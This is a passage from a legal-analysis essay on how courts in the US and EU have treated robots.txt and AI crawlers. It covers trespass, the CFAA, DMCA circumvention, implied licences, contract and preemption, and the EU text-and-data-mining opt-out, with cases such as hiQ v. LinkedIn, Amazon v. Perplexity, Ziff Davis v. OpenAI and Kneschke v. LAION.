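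This distinction made robots.txt less useful. A rule for every crawler looks more like published terms than a personal letter. An entry naming one crawler is closer to a letter, but neither judgment depended on such an entry, and both defendants had received much plainer warnings.

### Gates up or down

The Supreme Court narrowed the CFAA in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, searched a licence-plate database in exchange for money. Police rules forbade searches for personal purposes, but his login gave him access to the database. The Court held 6–3 that he had not exceeded his authorized access. Under the ruling, a person exceeds authorized access by obtaining information from parts of a computer that are off limits to them, such as restricted files or folders, but not by having an improper reason for viewing information they are allowed to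 access.

The majority described the question as "gates-up-or-down", meaning that a person either can or cannot enter a system or a part of it. It did not decide whether a contract or policy can be a gate, or only a technical barrier. It also described the losses the statute covers as technological harms, such as corrupted files, which makes the $5,000 requirement harder to meet than it had looked after *Explorica*.

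Later that month, the Court told the Ninth Circuit to reconsider *hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn* in light of *Van Buren*. hiQ copied public LinkedIn profiles and sold employers predictions, such as which workers might leave. LinkedIn sent hiQ a cease-and-desist letter in 2017. hiQ sued first and won a preliminary injunction that stopped LinkedIn from blocking it.

Besides sending the letter and using technical measures against bots, LinkedIn had a robots.txt file that barred automated access except by crawlers it had approved, such as Google's. The Ninth Circuit described the file but gave it no weight in deciding the CFAA question. In April 2022, the court again upheld the injunction. It reasoned that anyone can visit a public website without permission, so the concept of access "without authorization" probably does not apply. It distinguished *Power Ventures* because Facebook's users had to log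 in.

On this view, the owner of a public page cannot use robots.txt to create the missing gate. The file is a request that a crawler can follow or ignore, so Chang and He's description of hiQ as "bypassing" LinkedIn's robots.txt is inaccurate. RFC 9309's disclaimer about access authorization, published five months after the ruling, fits this view.

hiQ's victory did not last. On the case's return to the trial court, the judge found that the company had breached LinkedIn's user agreement through its scraping and its use of fake profiles. The case ended in December 2022 with a judgment, agreed by both sides, under which LinkedIn received $500,000 in damages and a permanent injunction. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) treats the CFAA ruling as binding authority in the Ninth Circuit all the same. LinkedIn got the protection it wanted through an agreement that hiQ had accepted, after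 failing to get it through the anti-hacking law.

### AI agents

An AI agent that acts for a user raises the further question of who is accessing the website. The Ninth Circuit considered this in *Amazon v. Perplexity* in August 2026. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) describes the court as the first federal appeals court to consider how the CFAA applies to such agents.

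Perplexity makes a web browser called Comet with an optional AI assistant. When a user asks the assistant to find headphones on Amazon, it takes screenshots of the page and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for navigating the site. The user's browser sends all the requests to Amazon, including those from within the user's password-protected account.

Amazon had told Perplexity before Comet's release that Perplexity's AI products were not allowed to use its store. Perplexity declined to give the assistant an identifying user-agent string, the kind of name robots.txt rules use to refer to crawlers, so Amazon could not easily recognise and block it.

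Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the CFAA and California's equivalent. The facts resembled those of *Power Ventures*, with password-protected accounts, permission from the users and a cease-and-desist letter from the site. Judge Maxine Chesney relied on that precedent in March 2026. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) reports that she found "strong evidence" of a violation, barred Perplexity from using AI agents to access Amazon's systems, and ordered it to destroy the data its agents had obtained. The Ninth Circuit suspended her order during the appeal and then vacated it.

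The appeals court concluded that Perplexity had probably not accessed Amazon's computers at all, without considering whether Amazon's refusal was clear enough. The statute applies to "whoever" gains access, which means a person, and the assistant was "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". The user had entered Amazon's site, because the user's browser communicated with Amazon and Perplexity's servers never did. In *Power Ventures*, by contrast, the court had assumed that the company itself accessed Facebook.

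The judges also applied the rule of lenity, under which courts read an unclear criminal law in the defendant's favour. If using the assistant against Amazon's wishes were a crime, ordinary customers might be committing it. This is a good reason for caution with the CFAA in general, because a broad reading that helps a shop exclude a competitor could also expose the shop's customers to prosecution.

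The ruling is narrow. The court said it was not addressing whether Perplexity could avoid liability "in other contexts, including tort claims" (McCarthy, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, 2026). It added that Amazon could still regulate its users through terms of service. The court also left open whether Perplexity lacked authorization and whether Amazon had met the $5,000 loss requirement, according to ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026). Amazon asked a larger panel of judges to reconsider (Mealey's, *Amazon Asks Ninth Circuit For En Banc Review*, 2026). The court left the ruling in place on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026), and the lawsuit returned to the trial court.

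A crawler that collects training data usually runs on its operator's own servers, so the operator could not easily claim that a user had made the visit. If the crawler collects only public pages, however, *hiQ* probably protects the operator from the CFAA. The design with the most legal risk may be an agent that runs on its developer's servers and logs in to a user's account after the website has told the developer to stop. *Power Ventures* still applies most naturally there.

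Eric Goldman, a law professor who commented on McCarthy's article, doubts that these disputes have an easy answer. Amazon had made its wishes clear, and servers need some legal protection from hostile traffic. But website operators will claim more control than they should if the law supports every refusal, and ordinary people cannot check for permission before each visit.

### A return to trespass?

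Now that the CFAA is narrower, trespass claims have become more attractive to plaintiffs again. Reddit sued Anthropic in California state court in June 2025, alleging that the company scraped its site to train the Claude models. Crowell & Moring's *Northern District of California Court Holds State Tort and Contract Claims Not* lists trespass to chattels among the claims. Anthropic moved the case to federal court, and a federal judge sent it back in March 2026. Her order, quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Reddit Gets Anthropic AI Scraping Suit Sent Back to State Court* (2026), refers to allegations of "technical trespass and server impairment", wording that resembles what X had to add to its complaint. She decided which court should hear the case, not whether Anthropic had trespassed.

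Reddit also alleges that Anthropic publicly claimed to honour robots.txt while ignoring it on Reddit's site, as Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit, Inc. v. Anthropic, PBC* (2026) explains. This alleged deception supports a claim under California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Anthropic's crawler complied fully with the strictest robots.txt file in the Duke University experiment, but that is weak evidence of what happened on Reddit. A state judge heard argument on a motion to dismiss on 12 August 2026, according to Daily Journal's *Reddit, Anthropic clash over copyright preemption at demurrer hearing* (2026).

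Some scholars want courts to relax the harm requirement. *In the Mood to Exclude* (Atkinson 2025) argues that a website is a form of digital property, and that scraping should count as trespass when a bot intentionally circumvents reasonable technological barriers and the website loses value as a result. A news site could then base its claim on lost readers, even if its servers never slowed down. California would have to change its law substantially to allow this, because *Hamidi* separated harm to a computer from wider economic harm to its owner. The proposal would also help owners who block bots more than owners who only publish a robots.txt file, because the file is a request and a bot that ignores it doesn't circumvent a barrier.

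Chang and He would use negligence instead, because they think trespass is poorly suited to intangible harm. Under their proposal, crawler operators would owe website owners a duty of care, and robots.txt would help show what a careful operator does. This would give robots.txt a more direct legal role than it had in *eBay*. But a court would first have to recognise the duty, and judges are often reluctant to award damages in negligence for purely financial losses.

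### Did robots.txt harden through these cases?

No one in the main cases faced legal consequences simply for ignoring robots.txt. The table shows what the file contributed to each case.

| Case | How the owner had refused | What robots.txt contributed | What decided the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| *eBay v. Bidder's Edge* (2000) | Robots exclusion notice, telephone call, letter, blocks | Further evidence of refusal, and some support for the prediction of harm | Use of server capacity and the threat of copycats |
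| *EF v. Explorica* (2001) | Confidentiality agreement | Nothing | Use of confidential knowledge |
| *EF v. Zefer* (2003) | No explicit ban on scraping | Nothing, but a clear ban in the file might have counted | Zefer's help to Explorica |
| *Ticketmaster v. Tickets.com* (2003) | Terms on the website | Nothing | No interference with the computers |
| *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003) | Letter and blocks | Not relevant to email | No impairment of the computers |
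| *Craigslist v. 3Taps* (2013) | Letter and blocks | Nothing | Permission withdrawn from one visitor |
| *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016) | Letter and blocks | Nothing | Permission withdrawn for password-protected accounts |
| *Van Buren* (2021) | Police rules on use of the database | Not relevant to a police database | The officer's login covered the data |
| *hiQ v. LinkedIn* (2022) | Robots.txt, letter, blocks | Evidence of a refusal that had no effect under the CFAA | Public pages need no authorization |
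| *Amazon v. Perplexity* (2026) | Direct warnings | Nothing | The user, and not Perplexity, accessed the site |

Even in *eBay*, the judge would probably have ruled the same way without the robots exclusion notice. Owners who sue have usually complained to the defendant first, and a letter is better evidence of refusal than a file the defendant's crawler may never have requested. Robots.txt would matter most if it were the owner's only refusal, but few owners have brought such a case. *Are Robots.txt Instructions Legally Binding*, on Eric Goldman's blog, reports that a search of a large US case-law database in December 2025 found only 17 results for "robots.txt" or "robot exclusion". Goldman concludes that nobody yet knows whether a crawler must obey the file.

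Robots.txt gained some value as evidence of refusal, and that value rose and fell with the law, though the file itself hardly changed. Under the broad reasoning in *eBay*, refusal made ordinary use of a server wrongful, so proof of refusal mattered a great deal. After *Hamidi*, it mattered much less without proof of harm. *Zefer* might have made it more important again under the CFAA, but *hiQ* then left it with almost no value for public pages within the Ninth Circuit.

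The CFAA also fits robots.txt poorly. Owners mostly use the file for pages that a crawler can reach without a password, and the Ninth Circuit thinks access to those pages does not require authorization. A password, where there is one, is a far stronger sign of refusal than anything in robots.txt.

Other appeals courts do not have to follow *hiQ*. The Supreme Court left open whether a written policy can make access unauthorized, and the First Circuit has not withdrawn its remark in *Zefer* about explicit statements. A website owner in Boston could therefore still argue that a "Disallow" line addressed to a named crawler denies it authorization. The crawler's operator would cite RFC 9309 and a December 2025 copyright case in which a New York judge compared robots.txt to a "keep off the grass" sign.

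## What weight does robots.txt carry in US copyright and contract law?

So far, robots.txt has mattered in US copyright and contract law mainly as evidence of what a website owner permitted. Some owners have argued that a crawler that ignores the file breaks a digital lock, and two legal scholars think that crawling a site can form a contract on the file's terms. In the leading cases, no court has accepted either argument against a crawler that merely ignored the file.

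Copyright gives owners a better starting point than trespass or the CFAA. An article's copyright owner has the exclusive right to copy it, even if the page needs no password and the copying doesn't slow a server. Anyone else needs permission or a legal exception, mainly fair use, which courts assess case by case from factors such as the purpose of the copying and its effect on the market for the original. A "Disallow" line doesn't add to the owner's right, but it can help show whether the owner gave permission.

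### Silence as permission

A licence is permission to use a work. An owner can grant a non-exclusive licence without writing anything down, and a court may infer one from the owner's conduct. The person who copied the work has to prove that this implied licence exists.

In *Blake A. Field v. Google, Inc.* (2006), Robert Jones, a federal judge in Nevada, inferred a licence from an author's silence. Blake Field, an author and lawyer, wrote 51 works in three days in January 2004, registered the copyright in each and put them on his own website for anyone to read free. He then sued Google for $2.55 million over the "Cached" links in its search results, which opened Google's stored copy of a page.

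Field could have prevented those links by adding a "no-archive" tag to his pages. He knew this and left the tag out, and the judge found that he had set out to "manufacture a claim". His robots.txt file allowed all crawlers. The judge reasoned that Field knew how Google would use his pages and how to stop it, so Google could reasonably treat his silence as permission. Google could not have asked the owners of billions of pages individually.

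This ruling gave a voluntary web convention legal consequences for an author who had not used it, rather than for a crawler that had ignored it. Chang and He read the case very broadly, concluding that owners must publish a robots.txt file with prohibitions in it to avoid granting an implied licence. But the missing signal in *Field* was a tag rather than a robots.txt file, and the judge relied on what Field personally knew and intended.

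The implied licence was also only one of several grounds for the decision. The judge first held that users, not Google, made the copies when they clicked on the links, and he also found fair use. Field never objected to the copies that Google's crawler made when it first visited his site, the step that most resembles collecting training data.

A later case did involve robots.txt itself. Proskauer's *Parker v. Search Engines, Part II* (2008) describes a ruling against an author named Parker, who admitted that he had chosen not to use the file. The court treated his admission as conclusive evidence of an implied licence.

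In *AP v. Meltwater* (2013), the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York declined to extend this reasoning to an owner who had made no such choice. Meltwater, which sold a news-monitoring service, used a crawler to copy articles by the Associated Press (AP), a news agency, from the websites of AP's licensees, and sent excerpts to its subscribers. Meltwater argued that AP had impliedly permitted this by not requiring those websites to block crawlers with robots.txt.

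The court's test required that the copier request the work, that the owner make it and deliver it to the copier, and that the owner intend the copier to copy and distribute it. AP had written nothing at Meltwater's request, and the two companies had had almost no contact. Some courts do not require all three elements but still look for a "meeting of the minds" between owner and copier, and this court found no sign of one.

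The court also thought Meltwater's argument would reverse the burden in copyright law by requiring owners to prevent copying instead of requiring copiers to justify it. The argument would treat every crawler alike, although some make fair use of a page and others do not, and Meltwater had no evidence that robots.txt could specify which uses the owner allowed. AP also licensed some companies to scrape its articles, so on Meltwater's theory, AP and all its licensees would have had to update their robots.txt files whenever the list of licensees changed. The court added that websites worried about copying would have to exclude crawlers, which would make the web less open.

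Meltwater relied on *Field* and *Parker*. The court replied that the search engines in those cases honoured the tags and removed stored copies on request, and that the owners knew this. Meltwater, by contrast, reserved the right to disregard some robots.txt instructions.

*Meltwater* is a better guide than *Field* for AI training. The inference in *Field* makes sense where an owner knows about a particular use and can easily block it. Many owners published their pages before they had heard of AI training, so a court can infer little from their silence. Both decisions come from trial courts, however, so neither binds other judges.

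A developer may not need an implied licence because, as the court noted in *Meltwater*, a crawler that makes fair use of a page does not have to prove permission. If the use is not fair, a "Disallow" line makes it much harder to argue that the owner consented. Frankfurt Kurnit's *Is Your Site's Robots.txt Giving Content to AI Models for Free?* says that robots.txt used to appear in lawsuits mainly when defendants claimed permission, and that website owners now cite it to show that a scraper knew it lacked permission.

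### Is robots.txt a digital lock?

The Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) of 1998 added a different kind of claim. Section 1201(a) forbids people to "circumvent" a technological measure that "effectively controls access" to a copyrighted work. A measure effectively controls access if, in its ordinary operation, it requires people to apply information, a process or a treatment, with the copyright owner's authority, to reach the work. Password protection is an example. Circumventing a measure means decrypting the work, or avoiding, bypassing, removing, deactivating or impairing the measure, without that authority.

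This claim attracts website owners because it concerns how a scraper gained access, not only what it did with the copies. Appeals courts disagree about whether the owner must also link the circumvention to copyright infringement. In courts that don't require that link, an owner might win even if the copying was fair use.

In *Healthcare Advocates, Inc. v. Harding, Earley, Follmer & Frailey* (2007), Judge Robert Kelly accepted that robots.txt could meet the definition in unusual circumstances. Healthcare Advocates had sued a competitor in June 2003, and the competitor's law firm looked up old versions of Healthcare Advocates' website on the Wayback Machine, the Internet Archive's public collection of saved pages.

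Healthcare Advocates had added a robots.txt file a day or two before the firm's first search. The Archive's policy was to hide its existing copies of any site that had such a file, but some of its servers were malfunctioning and delivered the copies anyway. Healthcare Advocates accused the law firm of hacking.

The judge held that the file controlled access to the saved pages. When the Archive's servers worked properly, they refused every request for those pages, and only the website's owner could lift the block, by removing the file. He warned that the finding did not apply to robots.txt in general, which he did not consider comparable to a password or encryption.

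The law firm still won, because it had not circumvented anything. Its staff had requested the pages through an ordinary browser and received them. They knew that some pages were blocked, but the judge wrote that "lack of permission is not circumvention under the DMCA".

Robots.txt worked as a barrier in that case because the Archive held the copies and enforced the site owner's wishes against its own visitors. A company that runs its own crawler is in the Archive's position, not the visitor's, because it decides whether its software follows the file.

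On 15 December 2025, Judge Sidney Stein dismissed the circumvention claim in *Ziff Davis v. OpenAI*. Ziff Davis, which publishes CNET and Mashable, alleged that it had used robots.txt to disallow GPTBot and that OpenAI scraped its sites anyway. Stein wrote that robots.txt files control access no more than a "keep off the grass" sign controls access to a lawn. According to the ruling, as quoted by Sookman, a crawler can reach the pages without doing anything except "impertinently disregarding the request", so ignoring the files was not circumvention.

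Ziff Davis tried to fix its complaint by adding detail about how robots.txt works. It alleged that reputable companies build their crawlers to automatically read and obey the file, so a compliant crawler cannot scrape a site that disallows it. It also alleged that OpenAI had encouraged site owners to rely on the file, found that compliance hindered its employees' work, and then reconfigured GPTBot to bypass robots.txt.

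On 18 December, Stein (2025), in *In re OpenAI, Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation*, refused to allow the new complaint because it would have been futile. Even if every allegation were true, he reasoned, robots.txt would affect a crawler only if its maker chose to program it to read and follow the file. Widespread compliance did not change the "precatory nature" of the requests, meaning that they express a wish and not a command. He did not need to decide whether OpenAI had bypassed anything.

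Ziff Davis had a reasonable argument based on the statute's phrase "in the ordinary course of its operation". If almost all respectable crawlers obey robots.txt, obedience is arguably the ordinary course. But the statutory test is what a visitor needs to get in, and a crawler needs nothing to get past robots.txt. If OpenAI did tell owners to rely on the file and then reprogrammed its crawler to ignore it, a deception claim would fit those facts better.

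The judge let most of the lawsuit continue, including a claim that OpenAI had removed copyright information from Ziff Davis's articles. Eric Goldman notes on his blog that the ruling concerns only section 1201, which he thinks is a strained basis for an anti-scraping claim. But he expects scrapers to cite the ruling in CFAA cases too, to argue that robots.txt instructions are legally irrelevant.

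### The SearchGuard lawsuits

Reddit has had more success with a circumvention claim based on a different measure. Reddit (2025) alleged that several companies, unable to scrape its site directly, took Reddit posts from Google's search results. One defendant, SerpApi, sells a tool for scraping those results, and Perplexity allegedly used it to supply its AI answers. Google protects the results with SearchGuard, a system of CAPTCHAs (puzzles meant to tell people from bots) and other automated checks.

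On 31 July 2026, a federal judge in New York allowed the main circumvention claims to proceed. The judge rejected the defendants' argument that SearchGuard cannot control access to text that any human visitor can read, and compared SearchGuard to a door with facial recognition that opens for residents but not for other visitors, as Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit Inc. v. SerpApi LLC* (2026) explains. SerpApi's tool allegedly got past SearchGuard using proxy servers and false user-agent strings. According to Frankfurt Kurnit, robots.txt matters in this lawsuit mainly because it helps show that the scrapers knew Reddit had not authorised them.

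Even a real technical barrier may not support a section 1201 claim if the company relying on it lacks the copyright owners' authority. Google brought section 1201 claims against SerpApi in December 2025, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers dismissed them in July 2026. She held that Google could never succeed where the search results contained no copyrighted content, according to PPC Land's *Google loses DMCA bid to treat search scraping like DVD piracy*. For results that did contain copyrighted content, she gave Google 21 days to amend its complaint. Google would first need to allege facts showing that the copyright owners had authorised it to use SearchGuard, Search Engine Journal reports. The judge in Reddit's case thought Reddit had already alleged such facts by describing agreements that required Google to protect Reddit's content.

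### Can crawling form a contract?

A contract usually requires an offer, acceptance, and consideration, meaning each side gives something of value. In a unilateral contract, one party makes a promise and the other accepts by doing something. For example, a person who finds a lost dog can claim the advertised reward without first writing to the owner.

The federal appeals court in New York applied similar thinking to an automated program in *Register.com v. Verio*. Register.com registers domain names and had to let the public look up who had registered them. Verio ran a robot that collected the new entries every day so it could sell web services to the new registrants. Each reply from Register.com included a notice forbidding use of the data for mass marketing.

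Verio argued that it had never agreed to this condition, because the notice came only after the data. Judge Leval (2004), in *Register.com, Inc. v. Verio, Inc.*, compared Verio to a visitor at a roadside fruit stand who sees the price only after biting into an apple. The visitor may owe nothing for that first apple, but someone who comes back several times a day, knowing the price, cannot keep eating for free. Verio admitted that it knew the terms, and the court upheld a preliminary injunction against it. The court said the argument would have had considerable force if Verio had made only a few queries.

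By imposing its condition, Register.com broke a promise to allow marketing by post and telephone, which it had made in its agreement with ICANN, the non-profit body that oversees domain names. Verio could not rely on that promise because the agreement gave outsiders no right to enforce it in court. A company can therefore make a binding commitment to a governing body that the people who benefit from it cannot sue to enforce.

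Chang and He apply the logic of *Register.com* to robots.txt. In their view, an owner who publishes the file offers access on the terms it contains, and a company accepts by sending a crawler that reads the file and then fetches pages. For consideration, they point to the visitors a crawler may bring to the site and the value of the information it collects. They argue that courts presume an intention to be legally bound in commercial dealings. If the file does not count as express terms, they would treat it as an established custom, which courts sometimes read into an agreement that does not mention it.

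They concede that an owner who disallows all access makes no offer, so no contract can form, and that the file then resembles a "no trespassing" sign. This excludes the most important case, because owners use "Disallow: /" to keep GPTBot out of their entire site. The contract theory works better where an owner allows a crawler into part of a site and it also accesses the rest.

Consideration is also a problem, because the crawler's operator receives valuable information but may give the site owner nothing in return. A search engine may send the owner visitors, but a crawler that collects training data may not. A court could perhaps treat a promise to obey robots.txt as consideration, but the operator usually hasn't made one.

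Notice may be even harder to prove. Verio received the terms every day and admitted that it understood them. Some bots in the Duke University experiment never requested robots.txt, so they never received any terms. An operator whose crawler did fetch the file could still argue that the published specification describes its rules as requests.

A Beijing court rejected the contract theory in *Baidu v. Qihoo*, which Chang and He discuss. The search engine Baidu had used robots.txt to bar its rival Qihoo, which copied Baidu's pages anyway. The court considered the file a unilateral declaration, not a contract, but still ruled that Qihoo had breached commercial ethics by ignoring it. Qihoo used robots.txt on its own site, so it evidently recognised the file as an industry convention. The ruling gave the norm more direct legal force than any of the American decisions did.

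US website owners can more easily rely on their terms of service, which can require crawlers to follow robots.txt. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit recommends adding this requirement but warns that courts are very sceptical of "browsewrap" terms, which a site posts without asking visitors to click anything. Reddit's lead claim against Anthropic depends on such terms. Reddit may do better than most sites because Anthropic is a sophisticated company that allegedly had actual notice of the terms, and because Reddit offered an authorised way to obtain its data.

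### When copyright law displaces a contract claim

Federal copyright law may block an owner's contract claim even if the contract is valid. Contract claims arise under state law, and Section 301 of the Copyright Act preempts, or displaces, a state-law claim if the work is of a kind that copyright covers and the claim protects rights equivalent to those in copyright. To avoid preemption, a claim generally needs an "extra element" that makes it different in substance from a complaint about copying.

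Claims of unjust enrichment, meaning that a defendant profited unfairly at the plaintiff's expense, have often failed this test. Judge Stein dismissed Ziff Davis's claim that OpenAI had unjustly enriched itself by training on the publisher's articles. The judge in the SerpApi case also dismissed Reddit's unjust enrichment and unfair competition claims, because both were essentially about unauthorised copying.

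A contract claim has a better chance because it alleges a broken promise as well as copying. In *Reddit v. Anthropic*, Judge Trina Thompson held in March 2026 that Reddit's user agreement imposed duties beyond those in copyright law. Anthropic had argued that the "mere labels" on Reddit's claims could not change the substance of the lawsuit, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Tries to Keep Reddit Scraping Row in Federal Court*. A lawyer quoted in the article thought Reddit wanted to avoid a pure copyright fight because such claims are harder to prove.

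Crowell & Moring go somewhat too far in suggesting that preemption may no longer shield AI companies from state-law claims. The judge was deciding whether the case belonged in federal court, which depends on a doctrine called complete preemption. Ordinary preemption is a separate defence, as Reddit (2026) argued in its brief. Anthropic could therefore raise it again in state court, where the two companies were still arguing about preemption in August.

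Other judges may be less receptive to contract claims. In 2024, a judge dismissed X's claims against Bright Data and held that copyright law displaced the contract claim over scraping and selling public posts. A contract based on robots.txt alone would be especially vulnerable to this argument, because its main term would be that the crawler must not copy certain pages.

### A request and a barrier

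Section 1201 protects measures that block bots whether or not their operators are willing to comply, as Google's SearchGuard does. Robots.txt stops only crawlers whose operators choose to obey it, so site owners who want section 1201's protection have a reason to add CAPTCHAs, logins and bot detection. Those measures cost more than a text file and can also keep out search engines, archives and researchers that would have obeyed robots.txt.

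The law also gives crawler operators a reason not to read robots.txt. If a crawler fetches the file and then ignores it, the site owner can use the server logs to argue that the operator knew the terms of a contract, or that it infringed copyright knowingly, which can increase damages. Never requesting the file avoids creating that evidence, although a letter from the owner would still put the operator on notice.

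Owners cannot solve this problem by wording their files more firmly. Judge Stein assumed that the instructions were clear and that most of the industry followed them, and the claim still failed. For robots.txt to bind crawler operators who would rather ignore it, some other source of law has to require them to check the file. A statute could do this by making permission to copy depend on whether the owner has opted out, as EU copyright law does for commercial text and data mining.

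## How did EU copyright law give a machine-readable opt-out legal force?

A 2019 EU directive requires every member state to let people copy works to mine them for patterns, unless the rightsholder has reserved that use in an appropriate manner. After a valid opt-out, anyone who copies the work for mining infringes copyright unless they have a licence or can rely on another exception.

The directive refers only to "machine-readable means" and does not name robots.txt or any other protocol, so national courts have had to decide whether an ordinary sentence in a website's terms qualifies. Appeals courts in Germany and Denmark have said it does not, although the German court was judging by the technology of 2021.

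### Articles 3 and 4 of the directive

Text and data mining (TDM) usually involves copying, and copying a protected work normally requires permission. The directive defines mining as "any automated analytical technique aimed at analysing text and data in digital form" to generate information such as patterns, trends and correlations.

Article 3 lets research organisations and cultural heritage institutions, such as libraries and museums, copy and mine works for scientific research if they have lawful access to them. They may keep the copies, stored securely, to verify their results. Rightsholders cannot opt out, and a contract term that forbids such mining is unenforceable.

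Article 4 covers everyone else, including companies. A developer that wants to copy a web page under Article 4 has to check three things:

1. The work must be lawfully accessible. Pages that anyone can open generally are.
2. The copy must be for text and data mining.
3. The rightsholder must not have "expressly reserved" the use in an appropriate manner.

If all three conditions hold, the developer may copy the page without asking or paying, and may keep the copy for as long as the mining requires.

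Article 4 of the directive gives machine-readable means as an example of an appropriate way to opt out for online content. Recital 18 treats them as the only appropriate way for content that is publicly available online, but says that they include "metadata and terms and conditions of a website or a service". Recitals create no duties, though courts use them to interpret the articles. Rightsholders can point out that Recital 18 mentions terms and conditions, and developers can reply that terms count only if a machine can read them.

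In the EU, a "Disallow" line in robots.txt can decide whether a commercial developer may copy a page, if the line counts as a valid reservation of rights. A refusal matters much less under US law, because fair use doesn't require permission.

However, Article 4 leaves owners who say nothing worse off. It makes them responsible for preventing mining, a kind of burden that the court in *Meltwater* refused to impose. This applies even to owners who, unlike the author in *Field*, don't know about the use.

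Article 4 also avoids the problem that defeated Ziff Davis's digital-lock claim against OpenAI, because a reservation only has to express the refusal in the right form, even if it doesn't stop anyone.

On Abbott and colleagues' scale, Article 4 added obligation and delegation to a practice that had neither, because courts can now enforce a valid opt-out. But it is less precise than RFC 9309 because it doesn't define "machine-readable".

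### Does mining include AI training?

The opt-out matters to AI developers only if Article 4's exception for text and data mining covers training. If it did not, they would need a licence or another exception whether or not the owner had opted out.

*Update on AI & Copyright* (2026), by the German digital industry association Bitkom, reports "broad agreement" that the exception applies to training. Bitkom's members benefit from that view, but the European Commission also took it during the AI Act negotiations. German courts are more divided. In *GEMA v. OpenAI*, a Munich court held in November 2025 that the exception covered copies made while assembling training data, but not the copies that arose when the model memorised song lyrics during training.

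The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, may settle the matter in *Like Company v. Google*, its first case on generative AI. Like Company runs Hungarian news portals funded by advertising. In July 2023, one of them reported that the singer Kozsó wanted to bring freshwater dolphins to an aquarium at Lake Balaton. A user later asked Google's chatbot Gemini to summarise the article, and Gemini described a 25-metre pool that the article had never mentioned (Rijo, 2026, *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways*).

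Like Company sued Google over both the training of Gemini's models and the chatbot's answers. It relied on a separate right that EU law gives press publishers over online uses of their publications. That right is also subject to Article 4. In April 2025 the Hungarian court referred four questions to the Court of Justice, two of them about training.

On 3 November 2026, Advocate General Maciej Szpunar advised the Court of Justice of the European Union to decline to answer the training questions. An Advocate General's opinion does not bind the judges. According to the Court's press release, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), he saw no evidence that Google had trained its models on Like Company's articles, and he did not consider training an "online use" of them.

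Szpunar nevertheless said that the mining exception generally permits training. Rijo adds the essential qualification that publishers can opt out. In *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, Szpunar (2026) warns that some of his views on the hypothetical questions are provisional and that he may refine them in future cases.

His advice on Gemini's answers was less favourable to Google. He thought a chatbot could infringe a publisher's right by bypassing an effective technical measure, such as a paywall, to reach an article, or by reproducing the article's wording in its answer so recognisably that a reader no longer needed the original. He also rejected Google's argument that publishers implicitly license chatbots to reuse articles that anyone can read.

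Digital Policy Alert's *Lawsuit on unauthorised use of press publications in AI chatbot outputs* still listed the case as under deliberation in late November 2026. Even if the judgment addresses training, it may do little to clarify opt-outs, because the Hungarian court did not ask what "machine-readable" means.

### The photograph in the LAION dataset

The most detailed rulings on that question come from a dispute over one photograph. LAION, a German non-profit association, built LAION-5B, a public dataset for training image generators. Hogan Lovells' *Robert Kneschke v. LAION e.V* reports that the dataset contains more than 5.85 billion pairs of images and text. To check that each description matched its image, LAION downloaded the images and ran them through an existing AI model. One of them, from a stock photo agency's website, was by the photographer Robert Kneschke.

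Under the agency's terms, visitors could not "use automated programs, applets, bots or the like" to access the site or its content for any purpose, including downloading and scraping. Bird & Bird's *Higher Regional Court Hamburg Confirms AI Training was Permitted* says that the clause also appeared in the website's source code. The clause was in ordinary English in both places. Kneschke sued LAION for copyright infringement and argued that the clause was a valid opt-out.

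The Hamburg Regional Court dismissed Kneschke's claim on 27 September 2024 because LAION qualified for the research exception, under which an opt-out has no effect. The court did not need to rule on the opt-out clause but indicated that it was probably valid under Article 4. Wolters Kluwer's *Kneschke vs. LAION* explains that the court required a reservation to be explicit and precise, and thought this one "easily" precise enough, although the clause never mentioned text and data mining.

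On machine-readability, the court reasoned that software could now understand ordinary language. Bird & Bird's *Long-awaited German judgment by the District Court of Hamburg* summarises the court's argument that the exception should not let developers build ever more powerful models without also using AI to find opt-outs. The argument is fair against a company that sells a model able to summarise legal contracts, but it is harder to apply to LAION, which downloaded the photograph in 2021, before such models were widely available.

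Kneschke lost again on 10 December 2025, when the Hamburg Higher Regional Court held that LAION could rely on both exceptions, either of which would have been enough. The judges considered a reservation machine-readable only if software can interpret the text, rather than just capture it, well enough for an automated process to exclude the content.

The judges assessed whether the opt-out was machine-readable based on the technology available when LAION made the copy. Kneschke pointed out that tools such as ChatGPT can read terms of service, but those tools were not in wide use in 2021. He also argued that someone could easily have programmed a tool to detect opt-out clauses at the time. The judges rejected that argument because he had raised it too late, and left open whether a developer might have to write its own detection software.

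Some of the ruling helps rightsholders. Kneschke could rely on a reservation made by his licensee, the agency, without publishing one himself. The judges also held that the person who copies a work must generally prove that no reservation exists, but if there is one, the rightsholder must prove that it was machine-readable at the time.

Lawyers disagree about how far the ruling applies to AI training. Bird & Bird read it as extending the exception to training generative models, partly because the judges noted that the AI Act assumes the exception covers such training. Hannes Snellman's *Text and data mining for AI training* says that the court expressly limited its reasoning to steps before training. The narrower reading fits the facts better, since LAION used the photograph to check a caption, not to train a model.

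The court allowed Kneschke a further appeal because the legal questions were important, and Hogan Lovells' *Robert Kneschke v. LAION e.V. (Higher Regional Court Hamburg)* lists the case as pending at Germany's Federal Court of Justice. heise online's *AI Training* notes that such an appeal examines legal errors and does not reopen all the facts. Kneschke will therefore probably struggle to introduce new evidence about what software could do in 2021. The federal judges could instead ask the Court of Justice of the European Union what "machine-readable" means, which would help people outside the case more than new evidence would.

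### News articles and rental listings

Courts outside Germany have considered what counts as a machine-readable opt-out in cases that did not involve AI training. In *DPG Media v. HowardsHome*, Dutch news publishers sued a news-monitoring company, which relied on the text and data mining exception. The Amsterdam District Court held in late 2024 that the directive does not prescribe one technical standard for opting out. According to Open Future's *LAION Round 2* (2025), the court still required that automated systems be able to detect and process an opt-out in practice. The publishers had not proved that their opt-outs met this requirement, so the exception applied.

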